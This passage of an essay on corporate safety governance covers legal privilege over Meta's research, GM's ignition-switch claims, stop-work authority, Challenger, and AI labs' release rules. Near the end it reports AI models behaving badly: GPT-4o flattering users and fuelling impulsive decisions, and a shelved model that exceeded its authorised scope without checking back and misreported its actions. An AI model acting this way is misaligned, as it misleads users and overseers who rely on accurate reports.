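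Privilege protects a conversation with a lawyer but not the facts discussed in it. Suppose a tester emails counsel to ask whether the 19 heavy users are a legal problem. The email is probably privileged, but a plaintiff's lawyer can still demand the usage figures and question the tester about them under oath. Even when a message is marked "privileged", courts still have to decide whether the label is right, according to David Levine, a law professor in San Francisco, cited in Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

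A company makes the first decision about which documents to withhold as privileged, and its opponents have to challenge the withholding of documents they can't read. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, reported that school districts and state attorneys general planned to seek sanctions against Meta. They complained that, months after the deadline for gathering evidence, Meta had handed over more than 73,841 documents it had earlier listed as privileged.

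Opponents can also invoke the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client used legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. They normally have to show good reason to believe both that the wrong took place and that the particular communication furthered it. A judge may read the documents in private before deciding. In a lawsuit by authors over how Meta trained its AI models, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson (2025) refused to apply the exception because the plaintiffs had cited no authority for applying it to a document written after the alleged crime was complete.

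### What Meta's researchers told the Senate

The dispute over Meta's research on young users has produced an unusually full public record of how lawyers can shape safety findings, though it concerns social media and virtual reality (VR) rather than AI. In 2025 six current and former employees gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied the safety of Meta's VR headsets and later answered written questions from senators.

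In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn describes lawyers reviewing sensitive research at Meta at every stage. He says they ruled out some studies because it would be "risky" for the company to have the data, and required changes to others so that they would collect less incriminating data. He says they also barred certain analyses, told researchers how to write up results and decided who could read them. By his account, they edited the results of nearly every report he published after 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents, and threatened researchers who objected.

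*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* describes how legal review affected one product decision at Meta. The company wanted to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, and Savage was the VR group's only researcher on young users. The obvious step was to study children aged 10 to 12. Leaders were pressing the team to hurry, but the lawyer assigned to Savage took several months just to identify a way to get permission, which Savage says never came. Savage resorted to reading public app reviews for signs that the headsets were exposing children to harm. Meta says it did consult children and their parents when it created accounts for this age group.

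During an interview in Germany, a mother encouraged her older son to keep talking about how his younger brother, who was under 13, used a headset. The researchers say that Meta then erased evidence of grooming and sexual harm because it was "too risky" to keep. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the episode, but told the Washington Post that privacy laws require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 if a parent has not given verifiable consent.

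The researchers answer that the mother did consent, and that the laws apply only to data that identifies a child or was collected directly from one. This may understate the scope of European law, which protects information about anyone a company could identify, even if a relative supplied it. But a lawyer worried about this could have asked the researchers to remove the identifying details and keep the finding.

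Meta denies the central charge. It told the Post that lawyers are not in a position to approve or reject studies and never edit results, and that research leaders choose the projects. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples to fit a false narrative. Meta also says it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Savage replies that approving a study is different from carrying it out. Meta approved Project Horton, which would have studied how to establish users' ages, and then dropped it, explaining that it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage says the parental controls were already on the market when Meta approved the project.

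Both accounts of the lawyers' role could be partly true. Savage says research managers repeatedly told the team to defer to the lawyers. If so, Meta can be right that its lawyers only give advice, and a researcher on that team can still be right that a lawyer stopped a study, because the team's own managers wouldn't let them refuse the advice.

The purpose of the review is also disputed. Meta says it wanted to ensure that research was accurate and that product teams used it. According to Savage, the lawyers said the aim was to "mitigate risk" to Meta. An internal explanation of the new rules weighed Meta's "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations".

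### Why courts disagreed about four documents

Judges have since read messages in which other Meta researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. The District of Columbia is suing Meta under its consumer protection law over teenagers' mental health. During the exchange of evidence, Meta took back four documents and claimed privilege over them. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing many federal lawsuits on the same subject.

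Williams, the judge in the District's case, described the documents in her order of October 23, 2025. In two of them, researchers relay advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. Another concerns lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The last is about a presentation the researchers planned to give Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams found that counsel had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block", "button up", "limit" and "update" their research.

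Williams applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to produce the documents. But she found only probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe that Meta had acted on the advice in order to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She expressly left open whether it had done so. Meta called the conversations "routine" and "appropriate" and said that no research findings were deleted or destroyed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, saying Meta couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

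A week later, on January 12, the federal court in California considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the ruling at the time. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through the ruling document by document, but cites it under a June date. The court accepted that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could lose its protection, but found that nobody had destroyed anything in this case.

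Two of the documents concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. Researchers had discussed changing its wording but hadn't done so, and Meta had already produced seven versions of the study. Another document dealt with redesigning the same study, and earlier drafts survived in an archive. The presentation slides did change after the lawyers suggested edits, but Meta still had the earlier slides. The court ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. It warned that a basic premise of its ruling would be gone if those versions didn't exist.

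The federal court followed the same approach in an order of May 18, unsealed in June. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang rejected another attempt by state attorneys general to use the exception, this time over a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce the original, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

The D.C. and federal judges were applying different law to different evidence:

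| | D.C. Superior Court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct the judge looked for | Advice meant to obscure Meta's liability | Destruction or irreversible alteration of evidence |
| Proof required | Probable cause | More likely than not, under the regional appeals court's precedent |
| Evidence considered | The four documents and the parties' arguments | The documents, sworn statements from employees and answers to the court's questions |
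| Importance of earlier drafts | Played no part in the decision | Decisive |

The difference in proof and the sworn statements come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta. The brief also quotes a Los Angeles judge who refused to apply the exception on January 15. Under that ruling, advice about directing, describing and publishing research stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

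In July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined Meta's request to overturn Williams's orders. This was a narrow victory for the District because Meta had sought mandamus, an exceptional order to a lower court. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the appeals court would have granted it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used legal advice to further a fraud.

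The federal approach is reasonable for a lawsuit, because the plaintiffs can compare the old slides with the new ones and show the jury what changed. Surviving drafts help much less in release review. An executive who sees only the edited slides decides whether to release the product without the missing material, even if a plaintiff can find the original in an archive years later. And if lawyers stop a study before it starts, there are no earlier versions to recover. Much of what Sattizahn and Savage describe is of this kind.

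In August, the federal trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, asked whether lawyers' comments on research were legal advice. Meta wanted to keep Sattizahn from testifying about its in-house lawyers, but the judge refused a blanket ban and said she would consider each communication separately. Federal courts in the region decide whether a communication is privileged by looking at its primary purpose, and in her view a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is mainly giving business advice. She would not uphold privilege for changes requested by "a lawyer with a business hat on".

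She did protect one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion. She also gave an example in which a lawyer asks for changes to report "A" and the company publishes the changed version as "A1". The lawyer's message might stay secret, but the researcher could still testify about what "A" contained.

Even so, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Sattizahn's testimony belonged in the trial, because he had studied VR and the states were suing over Instagram and Facebook. The settlement ended the trial early, within days, according to PBS's *Meta reaches 17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Other plaintiffs continued to contest the secrecy. In early September, lawyers for injured users asked for a special master, an outside official who would vet Meta's privilege claims, according to Law360's case page *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*.

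### The case for keeping advice secret

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, argue that Williams's reasoning would apply far beyond Meta. A company being sued constantly asks its lawyers how to reduce its legal risk, and good advice often makes it harder to sue. If a judge can treat such advice as "obfuscating" liability, almost any of it could lose its protection. The Supreme Court warned in 1981 that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all".

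Weakening privilege to expose hidden hazards could hide more of them, because employees would ask lawyers for less advice. Someone who thinks an email to counsel may be read aloud in court will phone a colleague instead, or keep quiet. The lawyer then hears about the hazard late or never, and can't tell anyone to stop. At the companion company, a product manager with this fear might leave the trial results off the intake form, and counsel would approve the launch without knowing about the 19 users.

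LCJ, which filed a brief supporting Meta, also objects on grounds of fairness in *Misapplying the Crime-Fraud Exception Threatens the Attorney-Client Privilege*. It says Williams never identified an actual crime or fraud that the advice furthered, and refused to consider the context of the messages. If a plaintiff can open a company's legal files by alleging fraud, many will try, and a company may settle a weak case to avoid the dispute.

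The Chamber and NetChoice also defend lawyers' edits, and they have a point that the researchers' accounts tend to overlook. An employee may present a personal guess as the company's conclusion. If a tester's draft says "The companion is addictive", counsel improves it by asking for the number of heavy users and a plain statement that nobody knows the cause. But if counsel also deletes the line about users seeing their friends less, she removes a fact that might change the decision.

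It is hard to say how many employees would stop consulting lawyers, because the brief relies on court opinions and legal commentary rather than studies of how employees behave. Its best argument also concerns only the conversation between employee and lawyer. A researcher can ask a lawyer in confidence whether a study would break privacy law, and get a frank answer, without the lawyer controlling what the study finds or who reads it.

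### How General Motors settled the crashes one by one

Lawyers can leave a hazard hidden without editing anything. In some General Motors (GM) cars from the mid-2000s, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position without warning. The car would then stall, and its airbags might not open in a crash. Judge Jesse Furman (2015), in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*, described how lawyers handled the claims that followed.

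GM learned of a problem with the switch soon after production began and issued a bulletin about it in December 2005, but it may not have connected the switch with the airbags. Between 2010 and 2012 an outside law firm, King & Spalding, evaluated three crashes for the company. In each letter, the firm described the accident, the engineers' findings, the state's law and the likely result of a trial, and then recommended what to do.

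In November 2010 the law firm reported that engineers had noticed an "anomaly", in which the car might have sensed that it was switched off while it was still running, but couldn't reproduce it. Its lawyers warned that a jury might award punitive damages and advised GM to settle. They described the same anomaly in July 2011, after another crash, and in February 2012, after a crash that killed Jennifer Melton, and recommended a settlement each time.

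This was sensible advice on a single claim. An unexplained fault makes a trial risky, so the company settles. But a fault that keeps turning up in crashes is a reason to look for a defect in every car with that switch, and settling one claim does not protect the other drivers. GM later identified 22 crashes of this kind between July 2005 and September 2012. In a 2014 investigation for the company, the lawyer Anton Valukas concluded that GM's lawyers had handled the claims one by one and had not reported the pattern to the company's top leaders.

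When the Melton family's lawyers questioned a GM engineer under oath in April 2013, they revealed that the switch in the 2008 cars was different, which GM's own lawyers had missed. GM and its counsel called the news a "bombshell". GM settled the case that September and told the safety regulator about the defect in February 2014, more than three years after King & Spalding's first letter. The law gives a carmaker five business days to report a safety defect. GM paid a $35 million penalty, and in 2015 prosecutors charged it with concealing facts from the regulator and with wire fraud, but agreed to defer the prosecution.

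Even then, Furman would not order the release of the law firm's remaining files. He found probable cause to believe that GM had committed a crime, but the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the lawyers' work was intended to further it. By then, GM had voluntarily produced most of the documents it had once withheld. Users can't count on the crime-fraud exception to expose a hazard in time. The exception requires a showing of intent, and in this case Furman ruled on it well after the recalls.

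A pattern of harm could also go unnoticed on the companion's support line. One lawyer might settle a distressed user's complaint with a refund and a promise of confidentiality, and a second lawyer might settle another the same way a month later. Neither would know that ten other users had called. To prevent this, the claims staff can send the safety team a few facts about every complaint of harm, without names or any legal assessment, and three similar complaints can trigger an investigation. Some investigations will find nothing, and a plaintiff may obtain the list of complaints.

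### Separating the findings from the advice

Keeping facts and legal advice in separate files protects the findings only if different people write them. Researchers design the study, run it and report what they found. Counsel reads the report and gives her advice in a separate memo. She should still see the plan beforehand, because a study can break privacy law. If she objects, she should have to name the law and suggest a lawful way to answer the question, not just say the study is too sensitive.

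The drawback is that a research report written without a lawyer's help will rarely be privileged, so the company has to assume that its opponents will read it. But the company may be giving up less protection than it thinks. If other judges agree with Gonzalez Rogers, a lawyer's comments on ongoing research won't reliably be protected anyway.

Researchers also need to file a dated copy of their findings in a system where nobody can overwrite it, before counsel suggests changes. The federal court left Meta's privilege in place mainly because drafts had survived, so this practice can protect the company as well as the evidence. It also preserves mistakes, and a plaintiff's lawyer may read out a tester's early guess as though the whole company had believed it, so testers have good reason to mark what they measured and what they only suspect. Where privacy law requires the company to delete personal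 details, the file can keep the anonymous finding and a note of who removed what.

A log of lawyers' edits to a research report shows whether the final version is still accurate. Each entry gives the old and new wording, the date and the name of the lawyer who asked for the change. The reasons can go in the legal department's file, where privilege may protect them. If the researcher believes that an edit changes the finding, both versions go to whoever decides on the release. The log also has to list the studies that lawyers advised against, since no draft of them will exist.

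Logging takes time, but the company can reduce the work by limiting the log to research on possible harm to users. Some lawyers will respond to the log by giving their advice over the phone, so the researcher should record spoken requests too.

Finally, the researchers need a way to reach decision-makers without going through the legal department. The presentation in the D.C. case was meant for executives, but the lawyers made their suggestions before the executives had seen it. At the companion company, the testers could send one page of findings to the safety team, the chief executive and counsel at the same time. Counsel could add a page of her own but couldn't shorten or delay theirs.

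Executives will sometimes receive rough findings this way, and a few will be false alarms. A chief executive who has read the testers' page also can't later tell a court that nobody warned her, so her general counsel may oppose the arrangement.

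## Giving employees the authority to stop a release

Even if nobody shortens the testers' page on the 19 heavy users, the chief executive may not read it until the evening after the launch, when 50,000 people have already installed the companion. This could happen without anyone overruling the testers if the launch doesn't have to wait for an answer.

Stop authority is an employee's recognised power to put a release on hold without first getting a manager's permission. The person who wants to launch then has to argue for lifting the hold, whereas an employee who can only give advice has to persuade someone to stop the release before the launch date.

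### Toyota's cord

The best-known example comes from Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a badly fitted part pulls the andon cord, which turns on a light to call a team leader. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. If they can't, that stretch of the line stops.

Kazuhiro Mishina studied Toyota's plant in Kentucky for a Harvard Business School case in 1992. Workers there pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and typically only one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls therefore took a minute or two of a team leader's time, so nobody had reason to resent a false alarm.

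In the 1980s Toyota ran a plant in California jointly with General Motors. John Shook, who worked for Toyota at the time, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that GM's managers were startled to hear that workers would have the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that workers would have an obligation to stop it. GM later installed cords for stopping the line in other plants, but Frank Langfitt reported for NPR in 2010 that supervisors at some of them yelled at workers who used the cords.

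A hospital may be a better comparison for an AI release than a car plant, where anyone can see a loose bolt and stopping the line for a minute causes little disruption. Problems in an AI release are harder to see, and stopping one is more disruptive. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adapted Toyota's system in 2002. As Cathie Furman and Robert Caplan describe in *Applying the Toyota Production System* (2007), staff who see something likely to harm a patient must report it at once and stop whatever could make it worse. A nurse who thinks a dose looks wrong can stop before finding out why.

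### Workers who could stop the job but didn't

Oil companies, refineries and builders use a similar rule, usually called stop-work authority. Under US offshore rules from 2013, everyone on a platform may stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and the company may not punish them for it. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the platform decides the danger is over.

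Workers elsewhere use this power much less readily than Toyota's workers pull the cord. In a 2011 survey by Phillip Ragain and colleagues at the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, workers in several industries said they stepped in on only about 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The consultancy sells training in how to step in, and the workers were describing their own behavior, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

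In August 2012, a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Employees had the authority to stop unsafe work, but the plant kept running while a crew removed insulation to find the hole. After about two and a half hours, the pipe burst and surrounded 19 employees with flammable vapor. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, suggested several reasons such authority fails: workers think the decision belongs to someone more senior, don't want to delay the job, or fear punishment.

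Researchers who study these crews have also questioned whether stopping is a single decision. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021), Jop Havinga, Kym Bancroft and Andrew Rae argue that workers mostly deal with danger by adjusting how they do the job. That is often sensible, but a team that adjusts to one small problem after another may never ask whether to stop. The companion's testers could spend six weeks rewording prompts and adding reminders, and reach launch day without having discussed a delay.

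A company that wants employees to use their authority to stop a release has to ask them to make a decision. It can require each tester to record "proceed" or "hold" before a release, so that saying nothing is no longer the easiest choice.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of each booster, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the seals would stiffen in the cold that was forecast for the next morning. The company recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch.

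NASA managers attacked the engineers' reasoning. Gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the engineers couldn't show that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. One of them, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend the launch. Challenger lifted off at about 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

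One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He said that launch reviews normally required the contractor to prove instead that it was ready to fly.

The evidence against launching Challenger was stronger than the engineers made it look. They compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights with no damage. It found damage on only three of the 20 flights launched at 66°F or above, but on all four launched in colder weather. Four flights were too few to prove that cold caused the damage, but nobody had any evidence that the seals would work at 36°F, so NASA could not have approved the launch if it had required proof of safety.

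In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers were applying their usual standards when they approved the launch, not breaking their own rules under pressure, as is commonly believed. Those standards gave little weight to an engineer's judgement without numbers to support it. If Vaughan is right, more conscientious managers might have made the same decision, and the company needs a different rule about who has to prove what.

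NASA required a signature from Thiokol before it launched Challenger. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so Joe Kilminster, a manager in Utah, signed the approval and faxed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. A required signature does not work as a safety check if managers can get it from someone more willing and the final decision-makers are not told about the objection.

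OpenAI has shifted the burden of proof for some risks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it reports that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. Boisjoly needed a rule like this, but OpenAI's covers only the risks on its list, so a tester worried about users becoming dependent on an AI companion would still have to show that the product was unsafe.

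### How likely does the harm have to be?

A company can decide whether to hold a release by comparing the harm the delay would cause with the harm it is likely to prevent. Requiring proof that a product is dangerous before stopping it, or proof that it is safe before releasing it, is not workable for every release, because nobody can prove much about a new product in six weeks.

Let p be the chance that the hazard is real, L the loss if it is real and the company releases the product unchanged, a the share of that loss a hold would avert, and D the cost of the delay. A hold then saves p × a × L on average. It is worth placing if

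p × a × L > D, or equivalently p > D ÷ (a × L).

Suppose a four-week delay to the companion costs $2 million, the loss if it harms people would be $100 million, and a hold would avert 80% of that loss. A hold is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%. A tester who thinks the chance is at least 5% should place the hold, since it would save at least $4 million on average and cost $2 million.

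If each hold had exactly a 2.5% chance of finding a real hazard, 39 of every 40 would be unnecessary. The 40 holds would cost $80 million in total, and the one that found a hazard would save the same amount. So a tester can place many unnecessary holds and still be using this authority well. A manager who judges testers by how often they are right will teach them to wait until they are nearly certain, and by then the product will be on sale.

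The company's threshold is higher because it doesn't bear the whole loss. Much of the harm falls on users, who may never sue. If the company bears only a quarter of the loss, its share is $25 million and its threshold rises to 2 ÷ (0.8 × 25), or 10%. When the chance of harm is between 2.5% and 10%, a hold is worth it for everyone taken together but costs the company more than it saves. An executive who correctly judges the company's interests can therefore still release the product in that range. Lawsuits narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the harm, and the board can narrow it by instructing staff to count users' losses in full.

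The same calculation makes the Challenger decision look worse. Endeavour, the replacement shuttle, cost NASA about $1.7 billion. Suppose that waiting for warmer weather would have cost $10 million and averted the whole loss. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if the chance of disaster was above about 0.6%, even with no value placed on the seven lives, yet the engineers had to show something close to certainty that the launch was unsafe.

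The formula depends on guesses, often made by people with an interest in the answer. A product manager can double D by including purchases that customers would have made a month later anyway. A worried tester can raise L by assuming that every user would be as badly affected as the 19. If L were $20 million instead of $100 million, the threshold would be 12.5%. The finance department should therefore estimate D, and the safety team should estimate L and a. The people who have heard the calls can best estimate p, though they may need help expressing a worry as a number.

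Delay can also harm users. A few weeks without an AI companion might leave some people lonelier, and holding back a security fix could be dangerous. D should include these losses as well as the company's own.

Some holds shouldn't depend on a calculation of costs and savings. If the law forbids a release, counsel doesn't need to show that obeying it saves money.

### Designing a hold

A rule for the companion company might distinguish a short hold, which gives people time to look into a worry, from a long hold, which gives them time to fix it:

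| | Short hold | Long hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who may place it | Anyone who built, tested or reviewed the product | The head of safety or product counsel |
| Evidence needed | One specific observation and the harm it could point to | An estimate of the chance, the size of the harm and the cost of delay |
| How long it lasts | Three working days, then a decision | Until someone meets a stated condition, with a review every two weeks |
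| Who may lift it | The head of safety, after speaking to the person who placed it | Whoever placed it, once the condition is met |
| Who may override it | The chief executive, in writing | The chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the board |

A short stop needs less evidence than a long one because it costs less. If four weeks cost $2 million, three working days cost about $300,000. Suppose a three-day look has an even chance of spotting a real hazard, which the company then fixes as well as it would have after a longer hold. The stop then averts 0.4 of the loss instead of 0.8, and the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.4 × 100), or 0.75%. This calculation leaves out the longer hold that might follow, and some delays cost far more than their length suggests, such as three days that push a product past the Christmas season. Still, the low threshold is a reason to let a junior tester stop a launch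 for three days on a hunch, provided the hunch is about something specific.

An employee's concern about an AI companion needs to be specific enough to investigate, but it doesn't need to be proof. For example, "Four of the users I spoke to have cancelled plans with friends to stay home and talk to it" is specific enough, even though four people are too few to prove anything, while "The companion feels wrong" is too vague.

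Anyone who can stop a launch might misuse that power, for example by holding a rival team's product out of spite or using repeated holds to win an argument about the design. A company can discourage this by requiring a written reason for each hold and new evidence before anyone places another short hold on the same release. Giving fewer people the authority would prevent more abuse, but it would also exclude some who know the product well, such as the support worker who took the calls after the memory update. Since workers in other industries step in too rarely, a company starting out can reasonably accept some misuse and tighten the rule later if it has to.

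A time limit can weaken a hold if the launch goes ahead automatically when it expires, because a product manager would only have to avoid the tester for three days. The release system should keep the product blocked until the head of safety lifts the hold, replaces it with a long one or sends the matter to the chief executive. The head of safety could then put off deciding, so a hold still undecided after three days should go to the chief executive automatically.

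The person who lifts the hold shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch date. On an offshore platform, the person with ultimate work authority shares the danger. A product manager at an AI company usually bears little of the harm from an unsafe release, but loses a good deal if the release is delayed.

That cost also affects who is willing to place a hold. If the $2 million comes out of the product team's budget, every tester on the team knows that a hold will damage their own team's project. The company can instead pay for holds from a central fund and move the team's targets back by the length of the hold. The team then has less reason to prevent avoidable delays, so the fund shouldn't cover a hold the team caused by skipping a required test.

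The chief executive needs some way to override a hold, because a tester may be wrong and a delay may also cause harm. The chief executive should name the hazard, give the reasons for going ahead, list what the company will watch for after launch, and personally sign the override. The board should receive the tester's original words with the override, because at NASA people higher up received the approval without the objection.

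### Who can block a release at the leading companies

The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly give the authority to stop a release to executives and committees. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive, whom the board can overrule. The *Preparedness Framework* also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a fair way to avoid needless delay, but it asks the people responsible for objecting to hold back before anyone has heard their objections.

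OpenAI's strictest rule applies even if no employee objects. If a model reaches the Critical level of capability in one of the framework's categories, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be at that level. Constantin reports that it paused about two weeks of training for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing power. A company can evidently accept substantial delays and expense when it believes the danger is large enough.

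Anthropic involves more people in the decision. Under its 2025 rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. However, the officer is a senior executive, so this arrangement does not give the staff who run the tests the authority to stop a release.

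The 2026 rules expand the Trust's role. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on the model adding little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Anthropic says that since April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

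Under its framework, OpenAI may use a similar argument to relax its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. No one outside the usual decision-makers has to agree. Anthropic's arrangement is better here, because every company can argue at once that others are already taking the risk, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this argument could lower standards across the industry.

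Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows the general release of a model that reaches one of its danger levels only after a governance body judges the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version named councils that might do this, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. On paper, this is closer to a veto than the power OpenAI's advisory group has, but the framework didn't specify who could overrule a council, so an outsider can't tell whether a refusal would stand.

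None of these rules lets an individual tester stop a release, and companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, but the leaders who decide on releases also decide on the changes. An employee who relies on a hold to block a release therefore needs to know whether the person who wants the release can abolish the hold.

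### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update came to be released.

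OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good individually. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users tend to like being agreed with, and the company thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, the update went through automated tests, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

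OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update on the testers' word alone. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' unease was harder to act on before the release than it seems in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, so "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky". OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of other signals to weigh, and if it delayed a release by a month for every vague concern, it would release very little.

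A three-day hold would have suited this case much better than either launching the update or withholding it. The testers could have worked with the researchers on emotional reliance and tried conversations in which a user is angry, deluded or about to quit a job. They might still have missed the problem. But delaying a routine update by three days would have caused little disruption, and ChatGPT had so many users that even a small chance of harm mattered.

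Releasing the update gradually instead would not necessarily have worked. OpenAI first tried it on a few users, who liked the model, but that was mainly what OpenAI measured. The companion company would make the same mistake if it launched in one city and tracked how many minutes users spent in conversation.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch. Previously, the tests it used to decide whether to block a launch had focused on harm by malicious users, and it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress. The company also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish the known limitations of both small and big updates.

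These changes were substantial, and the one about testers' impressions directly addresses the mistake. But OpenAI didn't specify who decides when an impression is strong enough to block a launch. If the people who approved the April update still decide, testers will get more attention but still won't have the authority to hold a release.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later OpenAI made the opposite decision. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

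Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it reported its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model would go beyond its original task without checking back for directions.

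The decision is consistent with what OpenAI promised in 2025, when it listed deception among the behaviors that would block a launch. Keeping that promise was expensive because the model was a flagship about to go on sale. But the testers had a much easier case to make than the GPT-4o testers did, because they had scores on named tests and an earlier model to compare them with, so nobody had to act on a feeling. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop a release when its measurements look bad, but only weak evidence of what it will do when testers are worried and the measurements don't show a problem.

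The public accounts don't show who made the decision, or whether anyone senior argued for launching. The delay may also have done little harm to a company that trains new models constantly. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* covered the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited weeks longer than planned. A startup with one product and three months of cash would find the same decision much harder.

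A hold on the public release also leaves open whether employees may keep using the model. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. In a separate case, after a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods. It turned the failures into new tests and rebuilt its safeguards to check whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately.

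## How an employee spots a hazard and raises it

An employee can stop a release over a hazard only if she notices it and is willing to mention it. At the companion company, a tester has listened to the heavy users' calls for six weeks. She has to work out whether she is hearing signs of danger or just a few devoted users, and then decide whether to tell anyone.

### What an engineer can and can't judge

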